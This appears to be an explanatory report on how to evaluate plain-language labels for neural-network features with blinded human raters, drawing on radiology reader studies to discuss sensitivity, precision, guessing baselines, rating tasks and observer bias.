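# Blinded human evaluation of interpretability feature labels

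## What a feature label claims, and what medical reader studies offer

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of what a component inside a neural network responds to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, write these labels or have language models write them. They rely on the labels to trace a model's computations, steer its behaviour and watch for things like harmful requests. A label can be wrong, so a person usually checks it by looking at some examples and deciding whether it fits. Blinded human evaluation is a stricter check in which the person doesn't see information that could bias their judgment. Radiology has long tested the people who read scans in this way, and much of its method also applies to labels.

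### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them as long lists of numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). A neuron is one position in such a list at a particular layer of the network. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero.

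Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each thing with its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations.

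A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding those directions. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and **b** is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they examined most closely. Later SAEs have a million or more features.

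This training does not attach a meaning to a feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that somebody has to establish the meaning afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs where a direction is most active and naming what they share.

Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are needed at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and that most native neurons in modern models have one main function. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of neurons to a judge model, which could then predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay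 little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations directly into English, without a dictionary of features. SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described them as a valuable tool in June. Labels need checking either way, because neurons and SAE directions both need descriptions. This report uses "feature" for both.

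### How a label is made

The basic method for labeling features has changed little since researchers first automated it for neurons in 2023. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, record where the feature activates, and collect the passages where it activates most strongly. A person or a language model reads these top-activating examples and summarizes what they have in common, and that summary becomes the published label.

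Feldhus and Kopf illustrate the step with three snippets, about childhood memories, an appreciation of science and a rewarding career. The resulting label, "Personal experiences or opinions", is a reasonable summary, but "sentences from a college application essay" fits the three snippets equally well.

Human label writers get similar material. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training better SAEs, they see short documents with the activating words highlighted and are asked to write a single sentence that covers all of those words. The instructions include "Try not to be overly specific or overly broad," but the writers must decide how broad is too broad.

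For large dictionaries, a language model writes the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) recorded activations over 10 million tokens and showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, 40 activating examples per feature, each 32 tokens long. They put the cost at about $200 per million features. They found that labels written from only the strongest examples were concise and accurate about those examples but often didn't fit the other inputs that activate the feature. Labels written from examples sampled evenly across activation strengths could be too broad to mean much.

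A label produced by this process is best treated as a hypothesis until it has been tested. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) class a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They say a label should, at a minimum, predict the feature's behaviour on unseen inputs, both those that should activate it and those that should not.

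### One label, several claims

For example, Bricken and colleagues labelled one feature as responding to Arabic script. If that hypothesis is right, the feature should fire on Arabic script, not fire on other text, and perhaps also push the model towards writing Arabic script. These are separate claims, and the team tested each.

"Towards Monosemanticity" tested a feature for Arabic script, which a computer can recognise from its character codes, so every token could be scored without human raters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, so the feature was rarely active on other text. The share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% at high activation.

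The feature was less reliable at firing whenever Arabic script appeared. In a set of random examples, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script feature fired at exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the script score was 0.74, substantial but low enough to allow many misses. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a feature's failure to fire does not prove that the information is absent, since another feature may carry it.

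To test the feature's effect on output, the team switched it off, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held the feature at its maximum while the model generated text, the text matched the label.

For other features, some of the claims hold and others don't. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words about reputation, though no simple description covers the inputs that activate it. A more worrying case for anyone who trusts examples is a feature that seems to match its label perfectly on the inputs where it fires but doesn't fire on many others that fit the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such features in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new passages resembling a feature's activating examples (more sentences about watermelon, say, for a watermelon feature) and counted how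 often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with high automated interpretability scores, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. That is a small minority, though the study had already excluded rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports a related failure, in which features stop firing when the text is reworded without changing its meaning, and finds it concentrated in rare features.

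Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the Arabic feature and the others presented with it because these were easy to analyse. They note that no simple computed test is available for a feature about fantasy games. Most labels are like this, so somebody has to read the text and judge whether the label fits.

### The reader study

Radiology depends on judgment in the same way. Radiologists can reach different diagnoses from the same mammogram. To evaluate a kind of image or a piece of software, researchers run a reader study, in which several readers each judge a set of cases. The researchers then score the judgments against a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth.

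*Noninferiority and Equivalence Evaluation of Clinical Performance*, for example, compared ways of producing and transmitting mammograms. Seven radiologists each read four versions of the images from 70 patients, giving 1,960 readings. The study determined who had cancer without using the radiologists' opinions of the images. A patient counted as positive if a biopsy confirmed a malignant lesion within two years, and as negative if biopsy or follow-up over the same period found nothing.

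*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes several design practices as uncontroversial. The cases come from the population in which doctors would use the test, and the readers resemble the people who would use it. The readers don't know which patients are ill or how common illness is in the set, and keeping such facts from them is called blinding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires studies with multiple readers and multiple cases before it clears some imaging products. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* gives guidance on these studies for software that helps radiologists detect disease.

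### The two-by-two table

The scoring rests on a table with four cells. For a feature, each input falls into one of them:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature active** | A: hit | B: false alarm |
| **Feature silent** | C: miss | D: correct silence |

Four measures follow from the counts:

- **Sensitivity**, A / (A + C), is the share of inputs carrying the concept on which the feature fires.
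- **Specificity**, D / (B + D), is the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature stays silent.
- **Precision**, A / (A + B), is the share of active inputs that carry the concept. Medical studies call it positive predictive value.
- **Prevalence**, (A + C) / (A + B + C + D), is how common the concept is among all inputs.

The Arabic feature illustrates the magnitudes. In a million tokens, about 1,300 are Arabic script. If the feature fires on 1,000 of them, its sensitivity is 77%. (The 1,000 is assumed; the prevalence and the 81% precision are measured.) There are then 300 misses and about 235 false alarms, and the specificity is 99.98%. If specificity fell to 99%, false alarms would rise to nearly 10,000 and precision would fall to 9%. When a concept is rare, precision depends heavily on how often the feature fires on inputs that lack it. This applies to most features, since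 Paulo and colleagues put the activating contexts for an SAE feature at under 0.01% of the total.

Precision therefore depends on the mix of cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used a set in which about a fifth of the breasts had cancer. This is far more than in real screening, because a study at the natural rate would need thousands of women to include a useful number of tumours. In that set, 323 of the 579 positive final readings were correct, a precision of 56%. Reweighted to a realistic prevalence of 0.6%, precision was about 3%, although the readers still caught between 85% and 91% of cancers. An evaluation of labels that uses equal numbers of active and silent inputs inflates precision in the same way unless the evaluators correct for the true proportions.

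A rater who sees only top-activating examples sees only the strongest activations in the upper row of the table. The rater can estimate precision at high activation but not sensitivity, because the misses are all in the lower row. In medicine, checking the truth mainly for cases that the test has flagged leads to an error called verification bias.

The names of these measures are easy to confuse, because either the feature or the label can be treated as the predictor. From here on, this report treats the feature as a detector of the concept, as a mammogram reading is a detector of cancer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) instead treats the label as a predictor of when the neuron fires, so its "recall" is precision in this report, and its "precision" is sensitivity. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for the share of active inputs that carry the concept,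 which this report also calls precision.

An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why both measures matter. Take six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat only. Four candidate labels score as follows:

| Label | Precision (their recall) | Sensitivity (their precision) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
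| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Precision alone cannot separate "pet" from "animal", since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, nor can sensitivity alone separate "pet" from "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues describe showing raters highly activating inputs as perhaps the most common way to evaluate a neuron's label. That procedure measures only precision, so it will pass labels that are too broad.

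### Where the comparison strains

Much carries over easily from medicine. Both fields have a detector, a rare condition and a truth that takes a lot of work to establish. Both also have to choose a threshold. Sossavi and colleagues set their AI system's threshold for flagging a lesion so that its sensitivity would match that of the human first readers, and a study of features must decide how strong an activation has to be to count as firing.

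However, people have different roles in the two kinds of study. A medical reader study evaluates radiologists by comparing their readings with biopsy or follow-up results. A study of labels usually evaluates the feature, and treats the rater's judgment of whether the concept is present in each input as the truth. A careless radiologist gets a poor score, but a careless rater makes the feature's score too high or too low, and the results table doesn't show this error.

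The larger difficulty is that a tumour is present or absent before anyone looks at the scan, whereas people decide where a concept's boundaries lie, and even the simplest concepts have blurred ones. Bricken and colleagues also found a Hebrew feature, some of whose strong activations fall on spaces and punctuation, which their character-based test does not count as Hebrew. Someone has to decide whether a comma in the middle of a Hebrew sentence is Hebrew text. The problem grows with richer concepts. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Those weaker activations are false alarms if the label is "the Titanic", but many of them are hits if the same neuron is labelled "sea travel in the age of steam". Tigges and colleagues accept that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what one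 counts as a single concept.

Researchers can also revise a label to fit the results, which they cannot do with a diagnosis. A researcher who learns that the Arabic feature skips the definite article may rewrite the label as "Arabic script except the prefix al-", so those examples no longer count as misses. The new label may well be better, but scoring it on the examples that prompted the revision does not test it. A test requires fresh examples and a definition of the concept written before anyone judges them.

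Unlike in the tumour example, a true, independent gold standard can be hard to get in medicine, as *How to avoid describing your radiological research study incorrectly* acknowledges. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, the researchers scored each reader against the answer the other two agreed on, and dropped the images on which those two disagreed. *Clinical Utility of AI-Enabled CT-to-MRI Translation for Degenerative Spinal Disorders* scored each radiologist against that same radiologist's reading of an MRI scan, because readers vary in how they interpret such scans. These two studies are closer models for most feature labels than the tumour example is. But dropping disputed images removes the hard cases from the score, and when a concept has no agreed boundary, the disputed inputs are the ones that would show where raters draw it.

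## What the rater is asked to do

"Human evaluation" can refer to at least six different tasks. In some, the rater sees a label and tests it. In others, the rater sees only example inputs, so a good score is evidence about the examples and does not directly test a label. In one, the rater writes the label. To interpret a result such as "85% correct", the reader needs to know which task the raters had and what they would have scored without understanding the feature.

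| Task | What the rater sees | What guessing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how plausible a label looks | The label and some examples | Nothing meaningful, since no answer is wrong |
| Predict from the label whether the feature fires | The label and a new input | 50% for yes or no on a balanced set; a correlation of 0 for strengths |
| Mark where the concept occurs | The label and a set of inputs | A feature firing at random has precision equal to the concept's prevalence |
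| Choose between two inputs | Examples (or a label) and two new inputs | 50% |
| Spot the intruder | Several active inputs and one silent one | 20% with five inputs |
| Name the feature freely | Examples | Depends on how the researchers score the answer |

### Tasks that test a label

Plausibility ratings are the easiest to collect. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and showed them explanations of 60 neurons in image models. The participants rated how many of the concepts in an explanation were aligned, precise and relevant, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). A high average shows that the labels look right to people who see them beside the images. Random clicking would average 3, but judging whether 4 is a good result also requires ratings for labels that belong to other features.

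A label can fit every input that activates a feature and still be badly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on training models to write better labels, describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labelled as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". The feature fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is such a verb, so the label would seem correct to a rater who looked at the active inputs. But a new sentence full of these verbs, about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, did not activate the feature.

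Predicting is a harder test because the rater can be wrong. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) distinguishes plausibility, which is people's preference for an explanation based on its correctness and coherence, from simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs from the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured both. Their explanations concerned the decisions of text and income classifiers, not single features, but the comparison also applies to feature labels. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did", and then predicted what the system would do with an edited input. The ratings did not predict who got the answer right. On text, the estimated change in accuracy from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal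 acknowledge that there could be a small relationship, but the result does not support substituting ratings for the prediction test.

A high prediction score shows that raters could anticipate the feature on the test inputs, but not that the label helped them. Hase and Bansal had participants predict twice, before and after seeing explanations. Guessing would have scored 50% on the balanced test set, but participants averaged 63% on text and 71% on tabular data before seeing any explanations. Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved accuracy on either type of data, and the larger gain was 11 points. If the study had reported only the final accuracy, readers would have credited the explanations with accuracy that participants had without them. Language models can also predict well without using the explanations, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability: LLM Simulators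 Can Bypass Explanations* (2026).

Few studies of feature labels run this baseline with people, and the human samples are often small. In the user study for *C²R*, three annotators each made 450 predictions about 30 features. Accuracy in these studies also depends on the share of test inputs that activate the feature. If a feature does not activate on 95% of them, a rater who always answers "no" will be 95% accurate.

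Marking is less demanding for the rater, who reads the label, looks at each input and says where the concept occurs, without having to think about the neural network. The researchers then compare the marks with the feature's activity. This is the only one of the six tasks that directly fills in the two-by-two table. Crowd workers have done it. If the feature is silent on enough of the inputs, a good result shows that it fires on the concept and rarely misses it. The guessing level is unusually low for rare concepts. A feature that fired at random would have a precision of 0.13% for Arabic script in the training text described earlier. Marking can't show that the label is the best available description, since a different label might match the activity just as well.

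### Tasks that leave the label out

The remaining tasks start from examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the intruder task for SAE features. The rater sees five inputs and picks the one that doesn't activate the feature. A correct pick shows that the other four inputs share something visible that the intruder lacks, but it doesn't show what they share, and two raters can both succeed while noticing different things.

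Free naming comes closest to what a researcher does when labelling a feature. It is hard to score because someone or something has to decide whether "branches" and "bare trees in winter" are the same answer. A good score shows that people can describe the examples sensibly. If several people give the same description, that also shows that the examples strongly suggest it. All of them may still be wrong about the feature's other inputs, as they would be with the film titles.

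In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to describe two features of an image model and then estimate, on a scale from 0 to 2, how strongly each feature would respond to new images. Most named the features correctly, as "branches" and "water", but their estimates had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the true activations, and people differed a good deal from one another. Six of the 20 test images didn't activate the feature at all. The seven participants who recognised all or nearly all of these had written more detailed descriptions. The study is small, with only two features, but it suggests that a correct name can still be too vague to predict activations from.

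### The two-image choice

For several years, the main task in studies of vision models was choosing between two images. The task comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, where researchers call it a two-alternative forced choice. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the internal features of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Participants saw nine images that activated a feature very strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it very weakly on the other. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appeared between them. Participants clicked on the one they thought would activate the feature strongly, rated their confidence on a three-point scale, and then saw the right answer.

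The experiments tested whether synthetic images help. Researchers make these by adjusting an image step by step until it activates a feature as strongly as possible, and many papers used them to show what a feature responds to. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. With no reference images they were right close to 50% of the time, so they could not reliably tell the answer from the two photographs alone. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay participants.

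Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to estimate the most that people could learn from the images. Accuracy rose when participants could see weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones, and three participants said the weakly activating images had been important in their decisions. The researchers were "often surprised" that participants had found the right image, and could not explain how the participants did it.

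Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to compare nine vision models. They drew 84 units at random from each model and collected answers from 30 people for each unit. More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks. To pass, participants had to get through practice trials, answer at least four of five obvious "catch" questions correctly, and finish neither too quickly nor too slowly. With photographs as references, participants answered about 80% of questions correctly, and they did no better on the newer and larger models than on GoogLeNet. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

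The team then made the task harder for two of the models by making the two test images less extreme while keeping the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply at the first increase in difficulty, when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. With synthetic references, it fell to nearly 50%. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images. But about 12,800 of the roughly 1.28 million training photographs activate it even more strongly, and the easier version of the task uses only the most extreme of these.

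*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) still uses this format, with a language model as the rater. The model gets either a text description or example images and picks which of two pictures activates a feature more, over 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and image encoder.

### What people score when the examples teach them nothing

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked whether 50% is the right guessing level for this task. If all the weakly activating images show corn, and one of the two test images does too, the other test image must be the right answer. A participant can work this out knowing only that the feature doesn't respond to corn.

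To measure the effect, they reran the task on units from two of the models that Zimmermann and colleagues had studied, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with uninformative images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. If the task measured only participants' understanding of the feature, their accuracy should have fallen to 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials, 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials, 51.3% to 55.9%). The first version by Colin and colleagues, from May 2026, gave the ViT-B/32 figure as 53%.

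The two baselines matter because they differ. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported ResNet-50 as the more interpretable of the two models, at 83% against 80%. Once each score is measured from its own baseline, the order changes:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60% | 53% |
| Points above baseline | 23 | 27 |
| Share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 57.4% |

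Colin and colleagues subtract the baseline and conclude that the ranking reverses. The last row of the table uses another common correction, and with it the reversal disappears. Suppose that raters understand the feature on a share *k* of trials and always answer those correctly, and that on the rest they fall back on elimination and succeed at the baseline rate *b*. Their score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, which gives

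*k* = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

By this measure the models are level, and with the more exact baseline of 53.6%, ResNet-50 is slightly ahead (57.5% to 56.9%). The difference arises because a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points and ViT-B/32 at most 47.

Each baseline also has a confidence interval of about two points either way, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats 40 answers from the same person as if they came from 40 people. The four-point gap between the corrected scores is therefore too small to rank the two models. The control experiment does show that the true floor can be well above the nominal 50% and can differ between models, so raw scores from this task can't rank models that are only a few points apart.

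### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues propose two replacement tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. In both, participants see a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps that show where in each photograph the feature fires. In one task, they then click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to fire (localizability). In the other, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5 (semanticity, called nameability in the May version of the paper).

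A click needs a correct answer to score against. The researchers get one from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and estimates from the effect which parts the feature depends on. Let *p* be the share of the image's pixels that are cooler on the heatmap than the clicked one, and let *p*μ be the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score *s* is

*s* = 0.5 · *p* / *p*μ, if *p* < *p*μ

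*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 · (*p* − *p*μ) / (1 − *p*μ), otherwise

The coolest pixel scores 0, a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, and the hottest scores 1. This scaling is meant to make features comparable whether they fire on a small spot or across half the picture.

Colin and colleagues call this scale "chance-anchored", and in the first version of the paper they wrote that a participant who clicks at random scores 0.5 on average. They rightly removed that sentence from the current version. For clicks spread evenly over the image, the average score is 0.75 − 0.5*p*μ, where *p*μ is the share of pixels cooler than average, so it equals 0.5 only if that share is half. When a feature fires on a small spot, most of the image is cooler than average, and if *p*μ is 0.8, random clicks score 0.35. The scale therefore penalizes features with a small, sharp focus. Models with more focused features still scored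 higher in this study, so this bias can't have produced that result.

However, people who don't understand a feature are unlikely to click at random. They may click on the main object in the photograph, which would score well for many features. The researchers could have measured how well by running the click task with uninformative examples, as they did for the two-image choice. They report no such control, so only the theoretical guessing level for the click task is known.

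Descriptions are harder to score. The researchers use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to measure plausibility, which is how similar a description is to small crops around the feature's strongest activations in the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with images from a different feature average 0.19, the guessing level, and actual scores run from 0.13 to 0.35. The researchers also measure agreement, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Neither measure compares a description with inputs beyond the top-activating examples. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an outside model can't directly establish whether a description captures the feature, but they defend using one as a practical substitute that treats all the vision models alike.

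They recruited about 440 people through Prolific and kept the 377 who passed checks set in advance, which left about 13,400 of more than 15,000 responses. The six models included two that had learned from labelled photographs (ViT-S and ViT-B), two that had learned from images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) and two that had learned from images with captions (CLIP and SigLIP). The table gives the median scores for interpretability and the average confidence:

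| Model | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat the four newer models of its size on all three measures of interpretability. It still led in the click task when the researchers rescored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, though the other models changed order.

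These scores describe whole models. The researchers collected only a few responses per feature so that they could cover about 500 to 1,300 features in each model, after a pilot study showed that this gives a steadier average for the model. A model with a localizability of 86% can still contain many features that nobody can locate, and the design isn't meant to identify them.

### Confidence and accuracy

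Of the six models, people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed with each other the least. DINOv2 also had the lowest localizability and the second-lowest plausibility. Colin and colleagues point out that other researchers have treated its features as a reference for interpretable ones.

The result needs some qualification. Average confidence varied little between models, from 3.38 to 3.68 on a five-point scale. DINOv2 and SigLIP were almost tied for last place in localizability, though SigLIP was clearly lower with the second heatmap method. Participants rated their confidence in their descriptions, not their clicks, so comparing confidence with localizability means comparing two different tasks. The correlation between confidence and plausibility was 0.34, but with only six models, that is compatible with almost any true correlation.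 The safest reading is that a model whose features inspire confidence may still rank near the bottom, so average confidence can't replace a test.

A rater's confidence in a single answer sometimes indicates whether the answer is right, depending on the material shown. Zimmermann and colleagues found that confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones for almost all of the models when the references were photographs, but for two models at most when they were synthetic images. A study that weights answers by confidence therefore has to check that confident answers are more often right on its own task.

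### From a good score to an understood feature

Papers often move from a high score to the claim that people understand a feature, or even that its label is correct. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Raters did better than they would have by guessing.
2. They did better because the examples or the label showed them what the feature responds to.
3. The test inputs are representative of the inputs on which the feature will fire in use.
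4. Someone who can predict a feature understands it and can say what it means.

To tell whether raters beat guessing, a study needs to know what score guessing would produce. Counting the answer options gives a nominal score, but running the task with the useful information removed gives a better estimate. Doing this raised the baseline from 50% to 60% for ResNet-50, and to 63% on text and 71% on tables for Hase and Bansal's classifiers. Most scores would still be above the higher baseline; 83%, for example, is far above 60%. The correction matters when a study compares two models or two labelling methods whose scores are close.

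The assumption that the examples taught raters what the feature responds to is harder to defend. Raters can choose correctly without learning this, either by elimination or by coincidence. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its strongest photographs would mostly show birds, so a rater couldn't tell from them whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. A rater who decides that it detects birds will still choose correctly nearly every time. The study's task allowed this, because it asked which set of reference images a test image fitted better, and participants could answer without any view of what the unit means. The examples did clearly convey something, since Borowski and colleagues found that accuracy rose from near 50% without reference images to 92% with them. To find out whether raters learned the right thing, a study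 needs test inputs that separate the rival ideas, such as a feather duster or a plucked chicken.

The usual test inputs are the strongest activations in a very large collection, so they aren't representative. Zimmermann and colleagues showed that raters' accuracy drops quickly away from that extreme. They considered whether their harder task, which used more moderate activations, was unfair because these might have a different cause from the strongest ones. They found that activations formed a single smooth curve with no separate cluster at the top, and took this as a sign that the unit behaves similarly throughout. That doesn't settle the matter, because two different causes can easily blend into one curve. But if moderate activations do mean something else, the case for calling the harder task unfair is weaker, because raters who had learned only the strongest cases would understand only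 part of what the feature does. The easy task also couldn't identify which units people would still understand on the harder one, because how far a unit's score fell was not strongly related to how high it had been.

The last premise links two abilities, predicting a feature and putting it into words, but a person can be better at either one than at the other. Most of Chiaburu and colleagues' participants had the right word but predicted only moderately well. Paulo and Belrose argue that the opposite can also happen. In their view, a feature is interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively, well enough to tell active inputs from silent ones, but a short phrase may not be able to express what the person has grasped, just as people can recognise a friend's voice without being able to describe it. Colin and colleagues show examples of features that participants could locate but not name.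 On average the two abilities do seem to go together, since models that scored well on clicking also tended to score well on plausibility (a correlation of 0.84 over six models), but a correlation across models is weak evidence about any one feature.

This objection counts against labels more than against features. If people can sense a feature's meaning but not state it, a poor score for its label isn't evidence that the feature is meaningless. A good score on a task without words isn't evidence for any label either, because the raters never used one. Understanding that people can't put into words is also of limited use to anyone who relies on a label to watch for harmful requests, because the person who studied the examples can't write it in a report or pass it on to a colleague. When a label fails, researchers can look for the reason by having raters sort new inputs for the same feature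 using only the label and, separately, using only the examples. If raters succeed with the examples but not with the label, the feature has a pattern that people can follow, and either the label is badly worded or no wording can capture the pattern. If they fail with both, a better label is unlikely to help.

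## Blinding: what is hidden, and from whom

A rater with a well-designed task can still be swayed by knowing that a feature came from a method the rater's own team invented. Blinding guards against this, but the word "blinded" is vague on its own, because a rater can be unaware of at least six different things:

| Withheld from the rater | What could go wrong if the rater knew |
|---|---|
| The method the feature came from | The rater looks harder for a pattern when the method is a favourite |
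| The study's hypothesis | The rater settles doubtful cases the way the researchers hope |
| The true activations | The rater sees the concept wherever the feature fired |
| Who wrote the label | The rater goes easy on their own label, or is harder on a language model's |
| Automated scores | The rater goes along with the score |
| Other raters' answers | The rater follows the majority, and agreement looks better than it is |

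What to withhold depends on the rater's task. Someone writing a feature's label needs to see its activations, because they are the evidence for the label. Someone marking where Hebrew text occurs should not see them, because they could influence the rater's judgment. For example, a rater who sees that the feature fired on a comma in the middle of a Hebrew sentence might mark the comma as Hebrew because of the activation rather than the text.

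The hypothesis is probably the hardest of the six to hide from a colleague. In *Limitations on the interpretability of learned features*, a researcher who tried to replicate the work of Bricken and colleagues recalls expecting a lot of the features. When one looked uninterpretable, the researcher blamed poor training settings, a bug or the shortcomings of the technique, and only later considered that a correctly extracted feature might be hard to interpret. The expectation affected how the researcher explained a failure, and it could as easily affect whether a rater records one. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) describes this kind of bias as conscious or unconscious, and as often favouring the new treatment.

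### What blinding leaves alone

Studies often combine blinding with a random order of presentation. Random order spreads the effects of tiredness and practice evenly over the methods. It also prevents raters from working out the method from a feature's position in the list, though they will still know the method if its name is on the screen.

Raters are independent when one person's mistake doesn't make the same mistake more likely in another. Hiding their answers from each other stops them copying but doesn't guarantee independence, because two members of one team can share expectations and make the same errors without discussing a feature.

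It also makes sense to hide from raters how the features and inputs were selected, since raters who know that half of the inputs are active will tend to answer "yes" about half the time. But hiding the selection rule doesn't make the selection fair. If a researcher picks the 20 most convincing features, even a perfectly blinded rater will report that they are convincing.

### What happens in medicine when assessors are not blinded

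In diagnostic research, the nearest parallel to a rater who can see the activations is a doctor who already knows the test result when deciding whether a patient has a disease. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) used 184 studies of 218 tests to estimate how this and other shortcomings affect a test's apparent accuracy. It compared the diagnostic odds ratio between studies with and without each safeguard. This ratio is (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives), and it is higher for better tests. It was 1.3 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9) in studies where the people deciding who had the disease knew the test result as in studies where they did not. That suggests a modest inflation, though the interval includes no effect.

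A weakness of comparing blinded studies with unblinded ones is that careful researchers tend to do several things well at once. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), Hróbjartsson notes that drug trials described as double-blind may also be larger and better run. It is more reliable to use trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same outcome in the same patients.

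In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged a yes-or-no outcome. For each trial, they calculated the treatment effect twice, once from each assessor's judgments, as an odds ratio (the odds of the outcome in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group). On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 36%. Yet in the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two assessors gave the same answer in a median of 78% of assessments, and the researchers traced the exaggeration to the misclassification of a median of only 3% of patients.

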